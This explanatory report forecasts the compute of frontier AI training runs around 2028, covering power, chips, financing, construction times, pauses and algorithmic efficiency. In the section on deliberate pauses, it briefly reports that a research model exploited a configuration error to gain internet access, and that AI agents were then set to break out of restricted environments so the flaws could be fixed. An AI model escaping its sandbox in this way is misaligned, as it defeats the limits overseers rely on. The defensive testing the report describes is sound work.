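A company can train one model in several data centres at once, usually through data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and calculates corrections to it from different examples. The sites then combine these corrections so that all the copies stay the same. Only the corrections have to travel between sites, which makes long distances manageable.

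Google trained Gemini across several sites, using groups of 4,096 chips, with each group holding one copy of the model, according to Lockwood's *multicluster training*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a much larger run, using 10 GW across 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre, is technically feasible. No company is known to have trained a model near that scale. Epoch AI describes clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and says demonstrations so far have used smaller systems.

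Hyperion alone is large enough for Meta to do a run of 2e28 FLOP, and training across sites would add to that. Anthropic would probably need multiple sites for a run of about that size, since New Carlisle alone provides about half the compute. If Anthropic also used all of its capacity at Amazon's sites in Madison and Ridgeland, it would have 2.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 1.8e28 FLOP in FP8. A company with 10 GW of Blackwell chips could do a run of at most about 6e28 FLOP in three months, and only if it stopped using the chips for everything else.

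### Comparing the estimates

The table gives each estimate in both number formats, with a factor of two between them. For Rubin chips the gap would be larger.

| Method | BF16 (FLOP) | FP8 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, 2025 | 5e28 | 1e29 or more | A company spends $140 billion on one system |
| Power, 2026 | 1e28 | 2e28 | A company controls 10 GW and uses 3 GW for pretraining |
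| Site, 2026 | 1.2e28, or half that with Rubin | 2.3e28 | Meta completes Hyperion on time and uses all of it for one run |

Nesov's estimate from money is about five times his newer estimate from power. Both imply similar spending, since 3 GW of capacity costs about $150 billion at current prices. In 2025 he priced Abilene, which uses about a gigawatt, at around $25 billion, but planned projects now cost roughly twice as much per gigawatt. He also assumed then that a dollar in 2028 would buy more than twice as much computing power as it bought at Abilene, whereas his newer estimate has the 2028 model trained on chips of the same generation as Abilene's. Part of the gap also comes from timing, since a system completed during 2028 might not produce a finished model until 2029.

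The newer estimates deserve more weight because they rely on sites and contracts that exist. They are not fully independent, since both are based on the same construction boom and a general shortage of chips or power would lower both. A reasonable central figure for the largest run of 2028 is 2e28 FLOP in FP8, with a range of 1e28 to 5e28. The low end is a run at a single site the size of New Carlisle, or a 3 GW run in BF16. A company would reach the high end only if it devoted 8 of its 10 GW to the run or trained for much longer than three months.

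How much headroom this leaves depends on the starting point:

- From GPT-4, 2e28 is an increase of about 1,000 times, or three orders of magnitude.
- From GPT-4.5, at about 2e26 FLOP, it is 100 times.
- From the estimated level of mid-2026, 1.3e27, it is only about 15 times, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Companies have therefore already covered about 60 per cent of the distance from GPT-4 to the 2028 run, measured in orders of magnitude. Applying the forecast thousandfold increase to the models of 2026, rather than to GPT-4, overstates the remaining growth by a factor of about 60. Estimates of the largest run so far range from 5e26 to 3.2e27 FLOP, which puts the remaining factor between 6 and 40. This factor covers only raw compute, and better algorithms could make the effective increase larger.

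Nesov's earlier range of 1,700 to 3,500 times GPT-4's compute for 2028 to 2030 also needs revising. In the same BF16 format, his newer figures imply about 500 times for the 2028 model and 1,200 times for the 2030 model.

### The price of the system and the price of the run

The 3 GW that Nesov assumes would cost about $150 billion to build at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, but estimates of the price per gigawatt vary. Quartz reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme had about 7 GW of planned capacity and an estimated total investment of more than $400 billion, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates Hyperion's capital cost at $61.8 billion, or $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At these prices, 3 GW would cost between $114 billion and $171 billion.

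The training run itself costs about $8 billion, less than a tenth of the price of the system. Three months is a twentieth of a five-year working life, so the run's share of the $150 billion price is $7.5 billion. Three gigawatts of computing, plus a fifth more for cooling and other overheads, would use about 8 million megawatt-hours in three months. At $70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $550 million.

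Rental prices offer a check on this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP to dollars by multiplying the chip-hours a run needs by the hourly price. At 40 per cent utilisation in FP8, a run of 2e28 FLOP takes about 7 billion H100-hours. At $2 an hour, close to what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024, that is $14 billion. If price-performance kept improving by 1.4 times a year until 2028, the same run would cost about $3.6 billion. The $7.5 billion figure lies between the two.

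A company could train a 2e28 FLOP model for the lower figure of $7.5 billion only if someone had already built the system and was willing to rent out all 3 GW at once.

### Why the final run gets only part of the compute

Nesov assumes the largest pretraining run uses 30 per cent of the company's capacity for three months, while the rest serves customers or goes to other research. The available accounts suggest that final runs have taken an even smaller share of the total compute over a full year.

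Final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Denain and Wu added estimates of this share for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The analysts estimated the cost of training each company's released models and divided the total by its research compute spending. The spending period began and ended one quarter before the release period, because companies pay for most of the work before a model comes out. The resulting shares were 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

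Most of the remaining money paid for work that makes the final run possible. Developers test new ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, generate synthetic data and train some models that they never release. Companies at the frontier have to try many approaches because nobody has yet shown which will work, while a company further behind can copy what succeeded elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. They also point out that experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending.

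Nesov's assumption for 2028 is in line with these figures. In his scenario, the leading company grows from 10 GW to 17 GW during the year, averaging about 13.5 GW. A training run at 3 GW for a quarter of the year uses 5.6 per cent of the year's compute. If half of the total goes to research, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, the run uses 11 per cent of the research compute.

But serving customers may leave less compute for research than that. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), large developers have put 60 to 80 per cent of their compute into inference. A developer with 10 GW would then have 2 to 4 GW for all research, and a 3 GW run would either displace almost every other experiment for three months or not fit at all. A company short of capacity might choose a smaller run even if it owned enough chips for a larger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

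A company could also devote a larger share of its capacity to the run. In its 2024 forecast for 2030, Epoch AI assumed that a developer might use as much as 80 per cent of its capacity for a large run at first and move chips to inference later. Using 8 of 10 GW would give 5e28 FLOP in FP8, two and a half times the central estimate. The assumed share therefore affects the result about as much as any technical assumption.

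### How earlier forecasts have fared

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known timetable for training clusters in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest cluster to grow tenfold every two years, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents and 100 MW in 2024 to 1 million and 1 GW in 2026, then 10 million and 10 GW in 2028. He expected the 2028 cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For 2030 he projected 100 million H100-equivalents, 100 GW and a cost of more than a trillion dollars.

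The first two steps happened roughly on time. Epoch AI records that Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and several sites were at or near a million in 2026. In November 2026, New Carlisle became the first data centre that Epoch AI lists at more than 1 GW of operating IT power. But companies may not use a whole site for one model. OpenAI reportedly used 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips for GPT-6 Astra, which are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026.

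His figures for 2028 now look too high for a single site. Hyperion's 3.7 to 4.1 million H100-equivalents would be about 40 per cent of his 10 million, and Fairwater Wisconsin's 2.3 GW would be less than a quarter of his 10 GW. A single company may have 10 GW by then, but it would be spread over many sites and shared between training, experiments and customers. In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI were reported to be considering a single campus with several gigawatts in 2028 and up to 5 GW by 2030, but OpenAI has since divided its expansion among sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan, Ohio and the United Arab Emirates.

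Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, which would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The forecast covered what would be technically possible, not whether companies would pay for it. It started from the 4e25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and assumed that training compute would grow about fourfold a year. On that path, the largest run would reach about 6e26 FLOP in mid-2026 and 1e28 in mid-2028. Nesov's estimates for those years are both about twice as high, which would put the industry slightly ahead of Epoch's path. If the largest run so far was only the size of Grok 4's, about 5e26 FLOP, the industry is slightly behind it.

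A year later Epoch AI restated the forecast in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It projected training runs of about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, needing about 10 GW, and clusters costing around $200 billion. Nesov also projects 1e29 FLOP for 2030, but with 7 GW, and does not expect 2e29 until 2031.

Much of the difference between these dates comes from assumptions about how long the run lasts. In 2024, Epoch AI allowed for runs of up to nine months, and in one example a 5 GW campus needed more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP. By 2025 it had seen reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months, and it argued that faster chips and better algorithms discourage long runs because a competitor who starts later can use them to overtake. Nesov assumes three months throughout. If a company trained one model on his 7 GW of Rubin chips for nine months, the run would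 use about 3.4e29 FLOP, well above Epoch AI's original forecast for 2030.

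## What could delay that run, and how growth slows afterwards

The central estimate of 2e28 FLOP for 2028 assumes that one company will control about 10 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2027 and use 3 GW of it to train a single model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, which fits the first assumption. Whether OpenAI gets there depends on electricity, chips, construction and money. A developer could also choose to delay the run.

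### Power

Epoch AI and EPRI, an energy research institute, expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. They start from training compute, which grows 4 to 5 times a year, and divide by two trends that reduce the need for power. Leading AI chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. Runs should also keep getting 10 to 20 per cent longer each year, which spreads the same work over more time. With middle values, power demand grows by

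4.5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 2.8 times a year

and the full forecast is 2.2 to 2.9 times, where 2.2 is the historical rate.

Nesov's 7 GW for 2030 falls within this range, but working back from 2030 at the same growth rates gives only 0.8 to 1.9 GW for 2028, less than his 3 GW. On the Blackwell chips he assumes, 0.8 to 1.9 GW would be enough for 5e27 to 1.2e28 FLOP in three months. More efficient chips would close the gap in compute, since Meta's Hyperion site could reach 2.6e28 FLOP with about 1.6 GW.

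Epoch AI and EPRI forecast demand for power but did not model in detail whether utilities could meet it, and they are least sure about the upper end of their forecast. A run of several gigawatts also implies a much larger total across all companies and uses, so they consider more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030. Half of that would be in the United States, approaching 5 per cent of the country's generating capacity.

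### Chips and memory

Manufacturers make AI chips by joining logic dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while logic dies did not. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that memory has risen from 52 per cent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 per cent.

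The supply of computing power is still growing quickly, though more slowly than in 2023. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's first Rubin sales. The world's total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. In November, Epoch AI found that it had grown 2.6 times over the latest year.

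Even if the total computing power of AI chips sold grows by a factor of only 2.6 a year, the world should produce more than enough chips for the 2028 run. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and at that rate the total would reach about 135 million by the end of 2027. Ten gigawatts of Blackwell chips equal about 10 million H100s, or 7 per cent of that total.

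A developer still has to outbid other buyers for chips, and then use them for training rather than for serving paying customers. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to reduce the share of capacity that a company gives to training than to prevent the company from reaching 10 GW.

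### Construction times

As projects get larger, they run into constraints that take longer to remove. Epoch AI estimates the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, at each level of investment:

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
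| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, though elsewhere in the same analysis it uses eight months and calls four months plausible. The delay matters because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They will probably pay for a tenfold increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one, so longer lead times postpone each decision. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with the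 added lead times Epoch AI expects it around 2035.

No such slowdown had appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year, and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Construction has also been faster than the analysis assumed. The analysis cited a completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 GW, but Epoch AI now projects that it will reach about that size in January 2028. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

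Lead times limit what companies can still change about the 2028 run. A chip factory started now will open too late, and so will most data centres that aren't already being built. If several current projects are delayed, a company can make up the shortfall only with capacity it already has or can rent.

### How long a run can last

Training for longer is the simplest way to use more compute without more chips. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It has also calculated when a run becomes too long to be worthwhile.

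Suppose a developer has to finish on a fixed date and can choose when to start. Starting early gives more training time but locks in older technology. If chips and algorithms together improve at an exponential rate g, a run of length L is worth an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and hardware price-performance at 1.35 times. The product is 4.05, and its natural logarithm gives g = 1.4 per year. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median. The uncertainty in the inputs widens the range to between 6.1 and 14.2 months. Faster algorithmic progress makes the best run shorter: at 6 times a year, the formula gives less than 6 months.

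Epoch AI's trend reaches the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit does not affect the estimates for 2028, which assume three-month runs. If a data centre were late, a company could compensate by training for longer, since 8.6 months on a third of the planned chips would use almost as much compute as three months on all of them.

### Money

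The companies that build most of the data centres are close to spending all the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To increase spending further, they would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on reserves.

So far lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Another $15.2 billion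 pays for data centres at five sites.

Much of this depends on the credit of larger companies. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the equipment debt if Anthropic stops paying, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Google gave similar support for the data centre rents. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise at 8.5 per cent interest, while most of the protected debt pays 5.75 per cent. Part of the difference is because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

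Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence for this is good for projects the size of this programme, but a 3 GW system would cost about three times as much at current prices. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. At roughly $35 billion per gigawatt for equipment, that would take up to $700 billion, and Broadcom would have to take on far more risk to support the same share.

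Companies can also raise money by selling shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which calls it the largest public offering in history. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the share price fell below the offer price of $83 within two weeks.

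### Deliberate pauses

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training that they had the chips to run. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, The Tribune).

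Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow an incident. In an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights (its parameters) and better alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety work. Smaller research runs continue, according to UA.News.

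Compute grows little during these pauses. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 3.5-fold a year, it grows by about 15 per cent in six weeks and 4 per cent in 11 days. Construction also continues during a pause, so a run that starts late can use chips that were not available on the original date, and the delayed model need not be smaller.

Longer or compulsory pauses would have a greater effect. Amodei wants federal law to require companies to assess risks before each new training run and to let a regulator block the release of models that are too dangerous. He also recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which UNN attributes to competition and investor pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how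 far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities.

In early December 2026 these were still proposals. OpenAI was training again, and Anthropic planned to start pretraining in January but said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security. Anthropic had also suspended general releases of new frontier models. If the suspension lasts, it could affect compute by slowing the revenue that pays for it.

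### Growth that can happen only once

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, including xAI and Google's and Meta's AI labs, probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses.

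Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly the remaining room for growth could run out. Suppose the two companies hold 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80 per cent within five. If the top four or five developers all grow this fast, the room runs out sooner.

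The newer figures shorten the timeline in the illustration. If world capacity grew 2.6 times a year instead of 3, the two companies' share would grow by more than half each year, doubling in 1.6 years and reaching 80 per cent in 3.2 years, which is early 2029 counting from the end of 2025. OpenAI may be growing too slowly for this, since its compute spending is only tripling each year. Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

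Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require the world's AI capital spending to multiply by 2.9 each year, assuming price-performance improves by 1.4 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

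A company could also enlarge a single training run by giving it 8 of its 10 GW instead of 3 and letting it last 8.6 months instead of 3. Together these changes would make the run almost eight times larger, which equals about 20 months of growth at 3.5 times a year. But the company would have to stop most other work during the run, and it could not repeat the increase for the next model.

### The slowdown after 2028

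In 2025, Nesov made the main argument for a long slowdown. His estimate based on funding uses growth of 3.55 times a year, which makes the largest training system about 2,000 times as fast in 2028 as in 2022. If budgets then stop growing, only price-performance keeps improving, at about 1.4 times a year. A second 2,000-fold increase would then take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

The argument applies if AI does not become a transformative commercial success before the money runs out. Nesov did not particularly expect that outcome but could not rule it out. If AI remains only mildly useful to everyone, he thought, the most successful companies might each earn around $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do. That could fund a project of about $200 billion every two years, but not the $770 billion system that the trend required by 2030. If AI can replace a substantial part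 of human work, the potential market is tens of trillions of dollars a year and this funding limit no longer applies.

One objection from readers of Nesov's post was that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink, making compute cheaper. Nesov calculated that removing all avoidable margins might cut the cost of a system by 60 per cent at most, which would save less than three of the 22 years. He later put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of a data centre's cost. Removing that would save less than one year.

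Another reader estimated the growth in training compute from the supply side, multiplying the growth in chip production by the improvement in chips and the growth in the share of chips used for one run. This gave about 3.4 times a year for the next few years, close to Nesov's figure. Over the longer term, he expected production to grow 1.3 times a year and chips to improve 1.2 times a year, for a total of about 1.55 times a year.

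Nesov accepted this as plausible because budgets would probably not stay completely flat. The largest telecommunications projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year. Similar growth from the AI projects of the late 2020s would multiply budgets by about 1.1 each year, and 1.1 × 1.4 is again about 1.55. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045. The rate is an average over uneven growth, because Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower level.

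Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, so if spending on AI chips stops growing, their research budgets may stop growing too. Price-performance could then improve by less than 1.4 times a year, which would slow compute growth further. Nesov replied to this objection that the trend has lasted for decades even though it was always hard to predict what would sustain it, but he used the trend as a reference point and did not claim that it must continue.

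A tenfold increase in compute takes 1.8 years if compute grows 3.55 times a year, 5.3 years at 1.55 times and 6.8 years at 1.4 times. The slowdown could be gradual. In Nesov's newer estimates, pretraining compute grows about 3.9 times a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2 times a year from 2028 to 2031, though some of the later growth comes from Rubin's unusual speed in FP8. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since even constant spending would keep adding to the stock of chips for years.

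### Whether revenue can keep budgets growing

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than assumed in the slowdown argument. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Anthropic alone had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, about two-thirds of the $100 billion that Nesov thought a successful company might earn without much better AI.

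These figures aren't fully comparable, because when customers buy through cloud platforms, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only its own share. This makes Anthropic look relatively larger. Growth may also have slowed during 2026, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye think the surge could be a temporary effect of coding agents becoming good enough for wide use in late 2025. They calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast, but it means growth must either slow within that time or transform the economy.

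The 2028 run is less extreme. Its ten gigawatts would cost $500 billion to build at $50 billion per gigawatt, or about $100 billion a year over five years, before interest and electricity. That annual cost is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026. A company with that revenue could afford it after less than another year of growth at recent rates, if it spent nearly all its revenue on compute. To cover its other costs too, it would need more revenue or outside money.

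How fast compute grows afterwards depends on how quickly revenue growth declines. You and Bye say that a maturing technology company's revenue usually goes from tripling each year to doubling, then to growing by 50 per cent, and finally by 20 or 30 per cent. If developers spend a constant share of revenue on compute and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, their compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, then 2.8, then 2.1, and finally about 1.7 to 1.8, as long as chipmakers can supply it.

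## Converting raw compute into effective compute

The largest run of 2028 should use about 1,000 times GPT-4's raw compute, but its developer will also have better methods than OpenAI had in 2022. A forecast based on raw compute alone would therefore underestimate the model. Effective compute covers both kinds of growth:

effective compute = raw compute × compute multiplier

If a run uses 10 times the raw compute of an earlier run and its methods are 3 times as compute-efficient, its effective compute is 30 times as large.

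Many forecasters work in orders of magnitude, which turns this multiplication into addition. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner adds expected gains from algorithms to expected growth in raw compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar sum for 2014 to 2023. Raw compute grew about a millionfold, or 6 orders of magnitude, and better pretraining methods contributed another factor of 22,000, or 4.3 orders, for a combined factor of about 22 billion.

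Such a sum is correct only if a method saves the same proportion of compute in large runs as in small ones. It also needs an accurate multiplier, and published estimates of that multiplier vary widely.

### How researchers estimate the multiplier

The direct way to convert raw compute into effective compute is to train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. This is affordable for small models, but no company will spend billions of dollars to find out how the methods of 2022 would perform in a training run of 2028's size. Most estimates therefore come from models that already exist.

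One approach is to pick a level of performance and find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date. In image recognition, researchers found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured improvement depends on the chosen level. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods look only slightly better. They might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from the newer methods.

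Ho and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model instead. They started from a scaling law with one error term for limited model size and another for limited data, and let both terms shrink over time:

loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The researchers fitted the other quantities to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. The rates g and h describe how fast the loss falls when N and D stay the same. The researchers used these rates to calculate how much smaller a newer model and its dataset can be for the same loss. The compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7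 a year, usually rounded to 3.

Text prediction misses much of what developers have improved since 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Llama models, because Meta trained each family with the same methods at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by

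e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50. The estimate of k rests on only twelve models, and results differ across the three families. The first two give savings by factors of 5 and 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers could not explain why. They also tracked the models with the highest b, whatever their capability, and found savings by a factor of about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

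Both statistical approaches have trouble separating the effect of compute from that of better methods, since newer models usually have more compute and better methods. The 2024 model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

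### The highest estimates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much larger figures. It sets a threshold at every fifth point on a benchmark index, finds the model that reached each threshold with the least training compute at each date between 2023 and 2025, and fits a line through those models for each threshold. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

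A comparison of two Alibaba models gives a similar rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That is equivalent to cutting the training compute needed by a factor of about 40 per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that it costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

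Readers objected that the results for individual thresholds ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, which they took as a sign that the method is unreliable. They also suspected that newer models do well partly because developers train them for the benchmarks. One reader suggested that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 might make later models look too efficient, because both used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Removing both lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16, so these two models do not explain the result.

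Other estimates are closer to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about 4 times a year and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of AI models. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* assumes that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year in total. If raw compute grows 3.5 to 5 times a year, this leaves a factor of 3 to 4 for better methods.

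Epoch AI reviewed most of this work, and its best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls 10-fold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. One of its examples, which avoids some of the statistical problems, compares two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The difference corresponds to a 2- to 5-fold reduction in required compute each year.

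### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most of the changes had a multiplier below 2.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. The transformer's multiplier therefore grows with scale.

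A second change, the Chinchilla paper's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, also seems to matter more in large runs. Developers who followed the best-known scaling law before then made their models too large for the amount of data, and the waste grew with the size of the run.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP:

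352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

This works out at 2.1 times a year since 2012. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total. Most of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few inventions in ever larger runs, and much less from new inventions.

The rate of progress depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers would improve by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, because the LSTMs fall further behind at each size. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series is about twice as efficient at every size, so its growth rate is zero.

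*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large runs. It describes an extreme case in which an algorithmic breakthrough would have little effect until there was enough training compute to use it. Epoch AI finds the evidence that progress has favoured large runs persuasive but not conclusive. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and applying the results to models of realistic size meant extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude.

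### Sparsity as an example

Sparsity is one example of a multiplier. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count towards training compute. A developer can therefore add parameters without adding operations per token, which lets the model store more of what it learns.

Vladimir Nesov, whose forecasts supply the central estimate for 2028, takes his multipliers from experiments published in January 2025. A model with a sparsity of 8, meaning it has eight times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token, has a multiplier of about 3 compared with a dense model. At a sparsity of 30, the multiplier is about 6. Both multipliers are close to the square root of the sparsity, so doubling the multiplier takes about four times as many parameters. Gundlach and colleagues use a lower multiplier from other studies, about 2 for mixture-of-experts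 models in general.

Suppose a developer has 2e28 FLOP for pretraining. A dense model would have an effective compute of 2e28 FLOP. A model with a sparsity of 8 would have 6e28, and raising the sparsity to 30 would double that to 1.2e29.

Nesov assumes that sparsity will rise from about 8 in the largest models of 2026 to 30 in those of 2028. The 15-fold increase in raw compute over that period would then amount to a 30-fold increase in effective compute. He lowers this estimate to about 20-fold because sparser models also need more training data, which may run short.

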